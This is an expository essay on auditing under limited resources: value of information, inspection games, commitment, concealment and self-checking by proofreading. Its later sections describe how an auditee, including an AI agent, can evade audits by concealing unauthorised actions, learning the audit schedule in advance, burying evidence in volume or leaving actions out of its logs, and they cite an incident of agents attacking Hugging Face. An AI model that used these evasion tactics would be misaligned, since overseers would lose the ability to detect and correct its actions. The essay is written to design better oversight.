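Usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require V to satisfy a condition they call *optional ignorance*. If the reader can make a prediction at all, it must be able to make that prediction whatever the source contains. As with Good's theorem, this guarantee holds only on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that a model can do better in a particular case by ignoring its input, and that estimates of usable information assume new cases come from the same distribution as the ones used to choose the prediction rule. A program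 that learned to read last year's logs might therefore do worse with this year's logs than with none.

An auditor can estimate usable information from past cases with known answers. Xu and colleagues show that, for suitably simple sets of rules, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. Like information gain, usable information can be positive even for a source that could never change the decision.

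The order of reading can also affect how much a limited reader learns. In the classical theory, X and Y give the same total information in either order. But Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, and that some functions are easy to calculate in one direction and hard in the other. They propose a measure, *epiplexity*, of how much structure a bounded observer can learn from data, leaving out whatever looks random to that observer. Epiplexity doesn't depend on any particular task, so an auditor can't use it by itself to decide what to read.

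### Reading with a limited memory

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, study an agent that must choose between two hypotheses but can remember only which of m states it is in. We can picture its memory as a dial with m positions, which it can turn after each record. Let γ be the highest likelihood ratio that one record can have, divided by the lowest. If the prior probabilities of the hypotheses are π₀ and π₁, the lowest error rate that the agent can approach is

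[ 2√(π₀ π₁ γ^(m−1)) − 1 ] / (γ^(m−1) − 1),

as long as γ^(m−1) is at least as large as the prior odds in both directions.

In the earlier test of one record at a time, a suspicious record multiplied the likelihood ratio by 3 and an ordinary one by 7/9, so γ is about 3.9. With a prior probability of guilt of 0.2, the error rates are:

| Memory states | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 15% |
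| 4 | 9% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 9 | 0.4% |

With two memory states, the condition fails, and the agent does no better than if it always guessed innocence. With nine, it is almost always right, so an auditor who can keep only a short running note loses little accuracy. These accuracy rates are limits, and approaching them can take a very large number of records. The agent must also sometimes change states at random.

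In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, Wilson (2014) studies a similar agent that must act when the evidence stops, which has a fixed chance of happening in each period. Halpern and colleagues explain that if this chance is small, the agent does best to ignore all but the strongest signal for each hypothesis. It would therefore ignore Summary C's weak alarms, even a thousand of them, if stronger signals were available.

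The best plan also makes the dial hard to move away from either end. Suppose the dial has positions 0 to 4, where 0 means confidence that a system is good and 4 means confidence that it is bad. One agent starts at 1 and another at 2. A little favourable evidence moves them to 0 and 1. If the evidence then turns unfavourable, the first may stay at 0 while the second moves to 4.

An agent that monitors a changing system needs to avoid getting stuck like this. Halpern and colleagues simulate an agent that gains 1 in each round if it runs a good system, loses 1 if it runs a bad one, and gets nothing if it doesn't run the system. It sees evidence only while the system is running, and in each round the system has a 0.1% chance of switching between good and bad. An agent that always knew whether the system was good could average only 0.5 per round. A simple rule with five memory states averaged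 more than 0.4, and one with two averaged more than 0.15.

### When the right conclusion is hard to compute

An auditor with plenty of memory may still be unable to calculate what a finding means. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) considers a decision-maker that knows exactly how its evidence is generated but has no table of how likely each finding is. An auditor with the source code of a logging program is in this position.

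Liu proves that no fast algorithm can find the best action after every finding from every such program, unless one action is best in every state or P = PP. The class PP contains questions about majorities, such as whether most settings of a formula's variables make it true. If P = PP, then P = NP.

We can see why in the release-or-hold example, where the auditor should hold the system if the probability of guilt is above 3/13. Take any logical formula, and let z be the fraction of settings that make it true. Liu's method can produce a program whose warning should lead the auditor to believe in guilt with probability

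(1 − z) × 1/13 + z × 5/13.

This is above 3/13 exactly when z is above one half. To respond correctly to the warning, the auditor therefore has to work out whether most settings make the formula true. The program either gives the warning or doesn't, so the difficulty doesn't come from the length of the log or the number of possible findings.

Accepting a slightly worse decision doesn't help if the guarantee has to hold after every finding. Suppose the right decision is worth 100, holding an innocent system is worth 70, and releasing a guilty one is worth 1. An auditor that always holds the system gets at least 70% of the best value without reading anything. Liu proves that no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee even slightly more than 70% unless P = NP.

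An auditor that only needs to do well on average can sometimes use simulation, running the program many times as if the system were guilty and many times as if it were innocent, then counting how often each set of runs produces the finding the auditor actually has. Liu shows that with high probability this gets within any chosen percentage of the best average value, and that the number of runs needed is roughly proportional to the number of possible findings.

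If almost every log is unique, however, the simulations will probably never reproduce the auditor's log. The auditor could first reduce each log to a simpler summary, such as its number of warnings. This discards information but may leave evidence the auditor can interpret. Like the earlier results on planning, Liu's hardness results are about the worst case, so particular sources may be easier to interpret.

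### How closely to read

Auditors can often choose how thoroughly to read a source. Suppose skimming log A takes 4 units of effort and reveals signs of misconduct in 60% of guilty cases, with the same 10% false-alarm rate as a full reading. It is worth 12 − 2.4 = 9.6, so its net value is 5.6, exactly the same as for a full reading. But the two are no longer equal once the auditor has read the self-report:

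| Plan | Reading | Holding an innocent system | Releasing a guilty system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read log A in full | 10 | 2.4 | 2 | 14.4 |
| Skim log A | 4 | 2.4 | 8 | 14.4 |
| Self-report B, then read A in full if B is silent | 10.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 14.2 |
| Self-report B, then skim A if B is silent | 4.76 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 12.76 |

When a self-report discloses no misconduct, guilt is less likely, so a full reading is less likely to catch misconduct. The extra detection saves 4.2 on average, but the extra reading takes 5.64.

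The auditor can also skim first, then decide whether to read the rest. Say the rest takes 6 units, and that a full reading catches everything a skim does without adding false alarms. If the auditor skims the log first and finds nothing, reading the rest is worth 7.5, so it should continue. That plan has a total of 13.2. After a silent self-report and a clean skim, reading the rest is worth only 5.4, so the auditor should stop.

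Skimming a source is not always a better use of effort than reading it closely. Radner and Stiglitz (1984) showed that, under certain conditions, a very small amount of information has no marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that useful information must therefore have increasing returns over some range.

In our example, a reading with detection rate d and a 10% false-alarm rate is worth 20d − 2.4, or nothing if this is negative. A reader that raised alarms at random 10% of the time would have d = 10%. If d is between 10% and 12%, the alarms are evidence but too weak to change the decision.

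Suppose the detection rate rises steadily from 10% to 60% over the first 4 units of effort, and an auditor has 16 units to spend on a hundred logs like this one. Skimming four logs for 4 units each would reduce the expected loss by 38.4, while glancing at all hundred for 0.16 units each would not reduce it at all.

The range where reading is worthless gets wider as the auditor becomes surer of its initial choice. Suppose the probability of guilt is 0.05 but the losses are twenty times as large. Skimming is then worth 3 and takes 4 units, while a full reading is worth 33 and takes 10. An auditor that rejected skimming without considering a full reading would miss a net gain of 23.

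Whether small amounts of information are worthless also depends on how we measure information. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) uses measures such as the average reduction in entropy, and assumes that the agent gets the most useful information available for any given amount. The first unit then always has some value, and each further unit adds no more than the one before, because the agent can take a small chance of strong evidence instead of weak evidence for certain. In the release-or-hold example, a 1% chance of learning the truth is worth 0.2. If the agent instead gets the least useful information for any given amount, small amounts are worthless for almost any initial belief.

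### Paying by the amount learned

In the examples so far, each source or depth of reading has had a fixed cost. Economists who study rational inattention often use a different approach, in which the cost depends on how much the agent learns. Liu cites models by Christopher Sims (2003) and by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015), where the agent chooses what kind of signal to receive, subject to a limit on information or a price for it. In a common version, the price is proportional to the expected reduction in entropy. Here is what the three sources would cost at 20 units per nat:

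| Source | Value of information | Expected reduction in entropy (nats) | Cost at 20 per nat | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log A | 15.6 | 0.248 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Self-report B | 6 | 0.105 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Summary C | 2.4 | 0.013 | 0.3 | 3 |

Summary C is now worth reading because it contains so little information that reading it takes almost no computation. If reading takes a fixed amount of computation, the auditor spends 3 units on the summary however little it learns.

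An agent in this model can design its own signal instead of choosing among these three sources. At this price, the best signal raises an alarm for 98% of guilty systems and 7% of innocent ones. It costs 6.8 and brings the total down to 8.9, compared with 12.76 for reading the self-report and then skimming the log. If the initial probability of guilt were below 0.5% or above 78%, the agent would not inspect at all.

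The model suits someone who can freely choose what to notice and understands it immediately, such as a person glancing at a row of dials. It is less suitable for an auditor that has to work through a log. After a confession, the log can't reduce uncertainty about guilt any further, so the model assigns zero effort to reading it, but reading it would still take 10 units.

An entropy price also does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. Whether a 500-digit number is prime is a yes-or-no question, so the answer reduces entropy by at most 0.69 nats and costs at most 13.9 units, the same as learning the result of a fair coin toss. Likewise, learning about guilt from an encrypted log costs no more than learning about it from the plain text.

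## When the inspected party can anticipate the inspection

The rules so far treat the auditee's behaviour as settled before the audit begins. But an auditee that knows how the auditor picks its sources can use that knowledge when deciding whether to misbehave, and the equation for V(h) doesn't cover this. *Inspection games*, a branch of game theory, model an inspector with limited resources who tries to stop someone from breaking rules that they have a reason to break. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) lists applications including arms control, tax audits and fare evasion.

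### Why a fixed ranking fails

Suppose an auditor can inspect one of two departments each month. Purchasing would gain 4 from a violation and payroll would gain 1. An inspection always exposes any violation that occurred, and a department that is caught loses its gain and pays a penalty of 6. If the auditor always inspects the department with more at stake, it visits purchasing every month, and payroll can break the rules every month without risk.

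A random choice works better. If the auditor inspects a department with probability p, the department's expected gain from a violation is (1 − p)g − pP, where g is the gain and P is the penalty. This is zero or less when

p ≥ g/(g + P).

The table gives this minimum probability for three different penalties:

| Penalty | Purchasing (gain 4) | Payroll (gain 1) | Inspections needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
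| 6 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 |

With a penalty of 6, at most one randomised inspection a month deters both departments, and the auditor can skip inspection in almost half the months. With a penalty of 1, the auditor must either visit both departments in about 30% of months or let at least one of them violate. For two departments, one inspection a month is enough if the penalty is at least the square root of the product of their gains, which is 2 here. *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) studies a repeated version of this problem, in which a principal can inspect at most one of two agents in each period and wants as few violations as possible over time.

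The choice has to be random from the auditee's point of view. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports on its own system over twelve rounds. In the main experiments, the company knows the audit schedule in advance, even when a random number generator produced it. A company that reports honestly in the audited rounds and exaggerates in the others then escapes detection under every fixed schedule tested. If the auditor published only the probabilities and drew the actual rounds in private, the company would run some risk of detection whenever it exaggerated.

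### Why the auditor has to commit

When deterrence works, the auditor finds nothing, so every inspection looks like wasted effort. Suppose the auditor oversees only the purchasing department, which gains 4 from a violation and faces a penalty of 6 if caught. An inspection costs the auditor 1, and a violation costs it 10 unless it catches the violation.

If the auditor expects the department to comply, it would rather not inspect. But if the department expects no inspection, it will violate, and then the auditor would rather inspect. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random. The auditor inspects with probability 0.4, which leaves the department indifferent between complying and violating. The department violates with probability 0.1, so the auditor loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average if it doesn't inspect, the same as its expected loss if it does.

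If the auditor can commit to inspecting with a probability just above 0.4, the department complies, and the auditor's expected total is only about 0.4. The auditor inspects as often as before, but violations stop because the department knows the auditor won't cut back on inspections once they seem unnecessary. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this advantage "leadership", in which the inspector announces its strategy and commits to it.

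Commitment also determines whether a heavier penalty lowers the auditor's expected total. If the penalty rises from 6 to 36, the auditor needs to inspect with a probability of only 0.1, and an auditor that can commit has an expected total of about 0.1. Without commitment, the department still violates 10% of the time, because that rate depends on the auditor's costs and losses, not the penalty. The auditor inspects less often, but its expected total is still 1.

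Committing first isn't always better. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, study cases where enforcement can repair the harm after a violation. An authority that waits can match its effort to the actual amount of non-compliance, but it gives up the chance to influence that amount in advance.

### Keeping an inspection in reserve

If an auditee can count the auditor's visits, it can wait until there are none left. Von Stengel's game has a fixed number of periods and fewer inspections than periods. The auditee sees each visit, and the game ends if the inspector catches a violation. With n periods and m inspections left, the inspector should inspect now with probability

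s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) b^(m−i).

The sum runs from i = 0 to m, C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and b is the penalty as a multiple of the reward for a successful violation.

With three periods, one inspection and b = 1, the inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/4. If it hasn't yet used its inspection, it visits with probability 1/3 in the second period and with certainty in the third. The overall chances of a visit in the three periods are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The inspector tends to wait because an early visit would leave the later periods unguarded. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the chances become 1/12, 1/12 and 10/12, because even a small risk of a visit is then enough to discourage an early violation.

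The formula doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded or what they were worth, so the inspector can follow it without knowing what happened in the periods it didn't inspect. Von Stengel also analyses a version where a caught violation is bad for both sides. If the inspector commits to its random schedule in that version, the auditee obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Without that commitment, the auditee sometimes violates them.

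### Choosing the penalty as well

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) lets the auditor set the penalty too. Its main example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital can audit one of many accesses, and it publishes its audit probabilities and its penalty. Heavier penalties have a drawback, because a fearful workplace may be less productive. In the example of the two departments, an auditor with one inspection a month would therefore choose a penalty of 2, the lowest that deters both.

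The general problem is hard because the effect of an audit probability depends on the penalty, so the auditor can't choose them separately. Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close as we like to the best policy in a reasonable time. It uses the fact that, under the best policy, normally every target is either just as tempting as the one the adversary would choose or needs no audits.

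*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends this to several auditors, such as separate finance and privacy teams, who can each inspect only some of the targets. With a penalty of 1, two auditors could deter both departments, but not if both were qualified to inspect only payroll.

### Checking part of a claim

An auditee usually tells the auditor about itself, and the auditor may have time to check only part of what it says. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), a speaker asks a listener to accept a request. Whether the request is justified depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check at most one of them.

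Suppose a company wants permission to release a system. The system's filter and its human review each have a score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and a release is justified if the two scores add up to at least 1. The auditor can verify one score. Here are three possible rules:

| Rule | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|
| Check the filter and approve if it scores at least 1/2 | 1/4 |
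| Let the company choose which score to verify and approve if it is at least 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Let the company choose which score to verify and approve if it is at least 2/3 | 1/6 |

The third rule is the best possible. The company will choose its higher score, so the auditor should let it choose but demand more.

No rule can avoid errors completely. Suppose one company scores 0.6 on both the filter and the review, a second scores 0.6 on the filter and 0.1 on the review, and a third scores 0.1 on the filter and 0.6 on the review. Only the first deserves approval, but the other two can say whatever it says. The second looks just like the first if the auditor checks the filter, and the third does if the auditor checks the review. Any rule that approves the first company must therefore approve at least one of the others some of the time, and the probabilities of error in the three cases add up to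 at least 1.

The auditor doesn't need to commit to the third rule, because they will still want to apply it after hearing from the company. If the company's higher score is exactly 2/3, the other score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2/3, so it reaches the necessary 1/3 half the time. The release is therefore probably justified if the verified score is above 2/3, and probably unjustified if it is below.

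The economists Gabriel Carroll and Georgy Egorov showed in 2019 that an auditor can sometimes learn every fact by checking only one. Suppose the company wants the auditor to believe that the sum of its scores is as high as possible. The auditor can pick one score to check, with probability proportional to the company's claim for it, and treat the total as zero if that claim is false. The more the company exaggerates a score, the more likely the auditor is to check it. A company with scores of 0.6 and 0.2 gets 0.8 by telling the truth. If it claims 0.6 and 0.9, the auditor checks the false score with probability 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. The company gets 1.5 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.6, which is less than it gets by telling the truth.

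This method fails if the company needs both scores to be good and gets nothing otherwise. A company with one good score then has nothing to lose by lying about the other, and the auditor can't be certain of checking the score it lied about. When the method works, it doesn't require much commitment, because the auditor expects the truth and so doesn't mind which score it checks, provided that checking takes no effort.

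Commitment matters much more in a 2014 model by Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman, where several people want the same thing and checking their claims has a cost. Suppose two project leaders both want a grant. Each knows their own project's value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and checking a claim costs 1. The auditor's best rule is to name one leader as the favourite. If the other leader claims less than about 4.5, the favourite gets the grant without a check. Otherwise, the auditor checks the higher claim and awards that leader the grant if the claim is true.

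This rule is worth 5.96 on average, compared with 5 for giving the grant to the favourite without checks and 5.67 for always checking the higher claim. Neither leader can gain by exaggerating, because a false claim wins only if it is the higher one, and then the auditor checks it. A check begins to repay its cost when the other leader's project is worth 4.5, because choosing the better of the two projects is then worth about 1 more than giving the grant to the favourite.

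Since both leaders tell the truth, each check costs 1 and only confirms what the auditor already believes. An auditor that hasn't committed to checking will be tempted to skip the checks. The leaders would then have a reason to exaggerate, and the rule would stop working.

### Auditing many claims on a budget

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an agency that pays people according to what they report about themselves. It commits to an audit probability for each possible report and fines anyone it catches lying. Suppose 100 people apply, the fine is 5, and an applicant keeps the payment even after a fine:

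| True band | Applicants | Payment | Audit probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 30 | 2 | 0.2 |
| High | 20 | 4 | 0.6 |

With these probabilities, someone in the low band gets 1 on average by falsely claiming either higher band, the same as by telling the truth. If the agency lowered the audit probability for either higher band, people in the low band would start claiming that band. If everyone is honest, the agency needs 30 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.6 = 18 audits.

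But 18 audits may not be enough to keep everyone honest. If all 100 applicants claim to be in the high band, 18 audits cover only 18% of them, and a false claim is worth 4 − 0.18 × 5 = 3.1. Each applicant can lie fairly safely because the others are lying too. Das and colleagues prove that the agency can't rule out this outcome unless its budget is above

n × (highest payment − second-highest payment) / fine for a false claim to the highest band,

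where n is the number of applicants. This comes to 40 audits here. With 41, a false claim to the high band is worth only 1.95, so people in the middle band would do better to tell the truth.

The agency won't need most of that budget if its threat works. It can promise to use the probabilities in the table if the claims match the proportions it expects, and to spend its entire budget on the high band if too many people claim to be in it. For any other pattern of claims, it can promise to audit nobody. With no audits, everyone would want to claim the high band, so such a pattern couldn't last either. The policy works in the model because the agency knows the true proportions, there are many applicants and they believe its threats. A real agency might find it hard to promise no audits when the claims look wrong.

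Unlike many of the earlier planning problems, this one is easy to compute. The agency needs to compare just a few policies for each pair of bands, so the time needed grows with the square of the number of bands. Das and colleagues also have a method for learning a good policy over many rounds when the proportions are unknown, in a version where each audit has a price.

The agency's guaranteed payoff is what it receives if indifferent applicants do whatever is worst for it. In one example with priced audits, this payoff is 0.25 at the exact threshold for honesty and almost 1.9 just above it. An auditor should therefore set its audit probabilities slightly higher than the formulas require.

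### When people have to review the findings

Automatic monitoring can check every record, but someone usually has to read what it flags. Suppose 50 of 10,000 records contain violations, and reviewers have time to read 100 flagged records, which they choose at random if there are more:

| Share of violations flagged | Share of innocent records flagged | Total flags | Violations the reviewers find |
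|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 239 | 17 |
| 100% | 5% | 548 | 9 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 90 | 40 |

The second monitor flags every violation, but it is the worst of the three because reviewers spend most of their time on innocent records. A violator's chance of getting caught is 34% with the first monitor, 18% with the second and 80% with the third. With a gain of 4 and a penalty of 6, the auditor needs at least a 40% chance of catching a violator to deter violations, so only the third monitor would work.

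*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds that the false-alarm rate matters as much as the power to detect violations when human reviewers have limited time to check flagged cases. In the paper's model, a regulator commits to a monitoring system. A firm caught in a harmful practice can stop, or it can pay to redesign the practice so that the regulator has to detect it again.

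If monitoring is weak, the firm keeps redesigning. A moderate increase in monitoring may produce more cases for the regulator without reducing the total harm, so a regulator that judged its progress by the number of cases could think an ineffective system was working. The firm gives up after the first detection only when investment in monitoring passes a certain threshold, and that threshold rises if the firm can also use AI to make redesign cheaper.

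### Audits that encourage concealment

We have assumed so far that an audit always exposes a violation. Gans and Holden (2026) drop this assumption in their working paper *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* In their model, an AI agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and how much to conceal the unauthorised one. Its provider chooses the audit probabilities and the penalties.

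We can add concealment to the example of the purchasing department, which has a gain of 4 and faces a penalty of 6. Suppose that for a cost of 1, it can hide a violation from three audits out of four:

| Audit probability | Expected gain from violating openly | Expected gain from violating and concealing | Chance that the auditor catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 12% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 2 | 10% |
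| 1 | −6 | 0.5 | 25% |

The last column is for whichever kind of violation has the higher expected gain. At an audit probability of 0.12, the department violates openly. At 0.40, which was enough to deter it before, it violates and conceals, and the auditor catches it less often than at 0.12. Even an audit probability of 1 doesn't deter it. Payroll has only 1 to gain, so concealment would use up its whole profit, and an audit probability just above 0.14 still deters it.

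An auditor's catch rate is the chance of catching someone who does violate. It can fall, say from 12% to 10%, because the remaining violators hide better, so a fall doesn't show that violations have become rarer. Gans and Holden also find that the harm these violators do to third parties can rise.

To find the required audit probability, we first divide the net gain from each kind of violation by the share of audits that would still expose it. This gives 4/1 = 4 for an open violation and 3/0.25 = 12 for a concealed one. We then divide the larger figure by the total loss from getting caught, which is the gain of 4 plus the penalty of 6. The result is 12/10 = 1.2, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. If the penalty were 26, the required probability would fall to 12/30 = 0.4. Larger penalties could make even very rare audits effective.

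If concealment hides the violation from every audit, no penalty can deter it, because the auditor never gets to impose one. Purchasing would then gain 3 for certain. The auditor would have to make concealment reduce the department's payoff by at least 4, remove the means of concealment, or make the authorised choice worth at least 3 to the department. For an AI agent that can't solve its task legitimately, the last option could mean giving it credit for stopping. If stopping earns nothing and the agent only loses the task's reward if it is caught, an unauthorised attempt with no downside of its own is never worse for the agent than stopping.

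The inspected party must also be unable to find out in advance whether there will be an audit. Suppose purchasing could learn this at a cost of 1. It would then violate only in months without an audit, for an expected gain of 4(1 − p) − 1. To deter this, the auditor would need to inspect at least 75% of the time. A larger penalty would not help, because a department that violates only when there is no audit never pays it. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to leaks.

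A person can lose only what they have, which limits how large a penalty can be. Gans and Holden point out that an AI provider can choose the size of the penalty because it writes the agent's training objective. But they warn that a stated penalty may not change how the agent ranks its options, and that the agent may give up nothing to conceal its actions if it uses the provider's resources. They apply the model to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and conclude that the penalties were too small and that the grader, which the provider had fixed in advance, was worth learning about. This is an interpretation of one case, so it doesn't test the model's predictions.

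### Burying evidence in volume

An auditee can make an audit less effective without altering any record, because the auditor can read only so much. If one record in a file of 20 reveals a violation and the auditor reads ten at random, the chance of finding it is 50%. That is enough to deter an auditee who gains 4 if the violation goes undetected and loses 6 if it is found. If the file has 100 records, the chance is only 10%, and the violation has an expected gain of 3. An auditee willing to commit the violation would therefore pay up to 3 to have the longer file. Making the records more complex has a similar effect. If the auditor recognises only half of the violations it reads, the chance of finding this one in the short file falls to 25%.

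Large organisations and complicated systems produce many records anyway, so a long file isn't proof of bad intent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when several AI agents work together, a human reviewer may struggle to understand what happened even if every agent's log is readable. The reasoning behind a decision is spread across many logs.

One response is to put the burden of proof on the auditee. If the auditor approves unless it finds a violation, every page it can't read helps a guilty auditee. Extra pages hurt the auditee if the auditor approves only after finding proof of good conduct within the ten records it can read. However, requiring proof also holds back innocent systems that can't supply a short one. In the release-or-hold example, releasing every system without inspection has an expected loss of 20. Suppose a share x of innocent systems, and no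 guilty ones, can supply a short proof that takes almost no effort to check. Holding every system without a proof then has an expected loss of 24(1 − x), which is below 20 if x is above 1/6.

The certificate from earlier, which 15% of innocent systems could produce, falls just short of this. But that share may rise once the auditor announces the rule, because developers of innocent systems then have a reason to prepare the proof from the start. A requirement that looks too strict on past cases may therefore be worthwhile after developers adapt. The rule still works badly if good conduct is hard to prove at all.

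The auditor can also require a particular format. *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) studies a listener who announces a set of conditions in advance. To persuade the listener, the speaker must present a description of itself, true or false, that satisfies the conditions. Such conditions keep the auditor's reading short, but they help the auditor only if a guilty auditee finds them harder to satisfy than an innocent one does.

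In Burnat and Davidson's simulations, a minimum sample size keeps companies from using small samples to get exaggerated rates accepted. The auditor accepts a reported rate if it is within the margin of error for the company's sample. Near a true rate of 50%, that margin is about 3 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 and 10 points for a sample of 100, so an exaggeration of 5 points fails with the larger sample and passes with the smaller one. A minimum of 500 limits the margin to about 4.4 points, which is small enough to catch the exaggeration. However, some honest companies may have fewer than 500 cases, and Burnat and Davidson note that a company could challenge any particular minimum in court.

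Formats and proofs don't help if the auditee has left the violation out of its records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's log can look the same with or without an unrecorded violation. The auditor needs evidence that rules out missing actions, such as a log from a gateway that every relevant action has to pass through. The auditor can then compare the two logs. An action that appears only in the gateway's log is an omission, and one that appears only in the agent's log may never have happened.

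In the model with concealment, such a record increases the share of audits that would expose a violation. If it raised this share from 25% to 100%, an audit probability just above 0.4 would again deter the purchasing department. It also leaves the auditor less to read, since a program can compare two long logs and produce a short list of differences.

A second reviewer doesn't have the same effect if it shares the first one's weaknesses. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits by their independence and gives the example of an imagined agent that checks purchase orders against invoices. The agent's report on its own exceptions gets the lowest grade, zero. An internal audit that repeats the checks with a second agent from the same model family also gets zero, even though the audit team works from the provider's logs.

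## Auditing one's own work

An agent auditing its own work can inspect each source with less effort than an outsider, because it already has the files and understands the vocabulary. It also has a better idea of where the faults are, because it may remember which steps it rushed.

When people audit their own work, whatever caused a mistake can also hide it. Someone who misunderstood a contract will see nothing wrong with their summary of it, however often they reread the summary.

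### What a second check is worth

Suppose a report contains ten errors on average, and each uncorrected error causes a loss of 2. Half are slips, such as mistyped numbers, and half come from the author's misunderstandings. A rereading takes 1 unit of effort and catches 80% of the remaining slips but none of the misunderstandings. A colleague's independent test takes 4 units and catches 60% of each kind of error. Correcting an error takes no effort.

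| Plan | Effort | Errors left | Loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| One rereading | 1 | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Two rereadings | 2 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| Four rereadings | 4 | 5.01 | 10.02 | 14.02 |
| Test only | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| One rereading, then the test | 5 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 9.8 |

After one rereading, a second is worth 1.6 and the test is worth 7.2. The test takes four times the effort but is worth 4.5 times as much, so it is the better choice. It would still be better if it caught only 39% of errors, slightly fewer than the 40% that a first rereading catches.

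To see why, let m be the probability that a check misses an error, and suppose two checks have the same m. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checks always miss the same errors. Both checks miss an error with probability m² + ρm(1 − m), so the share of all errors that only the second check catches is

m − [m² + ρm(1 − m)] = m(1 − m)(1 − ρ).

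Here each rereading misses 60% of errors (m = 0.6), and 52% of errors escape both, so the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 2/3. The second rereading therefore catches a further 8% of all errors, whereas an independent check with the same miss rate would catch a further 24%.

An author can lower ρ by checking in a different way. For example, adding up the original invoices again can expose a wrong total that looks fine on the page.

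### Estimating how many errors remain

Two readers can estimate how many errors they have both missed by comparing what they found. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, supposes that they read the same proofs independently. If there are M errors and the readers catch each one with probabilities p and q, they should find about a = Mp and b = Mq errors, with c = Mpq in common. So

M ≈ ab/c,

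and the number that neither reader noticed is about (a − c)(b − c)/c. If one reader finds 30 errors, the other finds 24 and they have 20 in common, the estimated total is 36. They have found 34 between them, so about two remain.

The estimate is older than Pólya's note. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* quotes a 1976 editorial that traces it to a 1949 paper by Edward Deming and Chandra Sekhar, and says demographers use it to estimate vital events. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) gives a rigorous theorem for Pólya's informal argument.

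Pólya calls independence an essential assumption. An author might read two clean copies of a longer report that contains 50 slips and 50 misunderstandings. Each reading finds 40 slips and no misunderstandings, with 32 slips in common, so the estimated total is 50. The author has found 48 errors and concludes that two remain, when 52 do. The estimate is too low because both readings catch the same kind of error, which makes the overlap large. If one reader concentrates on spelling and another on figures, they will find few errors in common and the estimate will be too high.

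The independent test corrects the author's estimate. It finds 60 of the 100 errors, including 24 of the 40 that the author found in one reading. Because the test is equally likely to catch every error, the share it catches of the author's 40 estimates the share it catches of all errors, which gives an estimated total of 40 × 60/24 = 100. One independent check can therefore measure how many errors the author is missing, even if the author's own readings can't.

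### When to stop rereading

In 1982, Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky studied how many times to proofread a document. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains their main case. The number of errors has a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of unrelated events, with a known mean λ. Each reading catches each remaining error with probability p. After n readings, λ(1 − p)ⁿ errors remain on average, and the next reading should catch a fraction p of them. If a reading costs c₁ and each remaining error loses c₂, the reader should stop at the first n for which

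λp(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ c₁/c₂.

The myopic rule is to stop rereading one's work when the next reading, considered alone, isn't worthwhile. The rule is optimal here because each reading is expected to catch fewer errors than the one before, so if the next reading isn't worthwhile, no later one will be either. In other problems, the rule can stop too early.

*Collective Proofreading and the Optimal Voting Rule* (Kim, Lee and Shin, 2022) gives an example in which a text is expected to contain five errors and each reading has a one-half chance of catching each remaining error. With a cost of 0.1 per reading and a loss of 1 per remaining error, the reader should stop after five readings, when about 0.16 errors remain on average.

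The reader can choose the number of readings in advance, because in the Poisson model the number of errors found is independent of the number missed. If the reader is unsure of λ, the best stopping point depends on the findings, because finding many errors suggests a careless draft with more to find. It also depends on the findings if errors can occur only in a fixed number of places, because each error found leaves fewer places for the rest. Ferguson and Hardwick (1989), in *Stopping rules for proofreading*, show that the myopic rule is still optimal in many important cases of this second kind.

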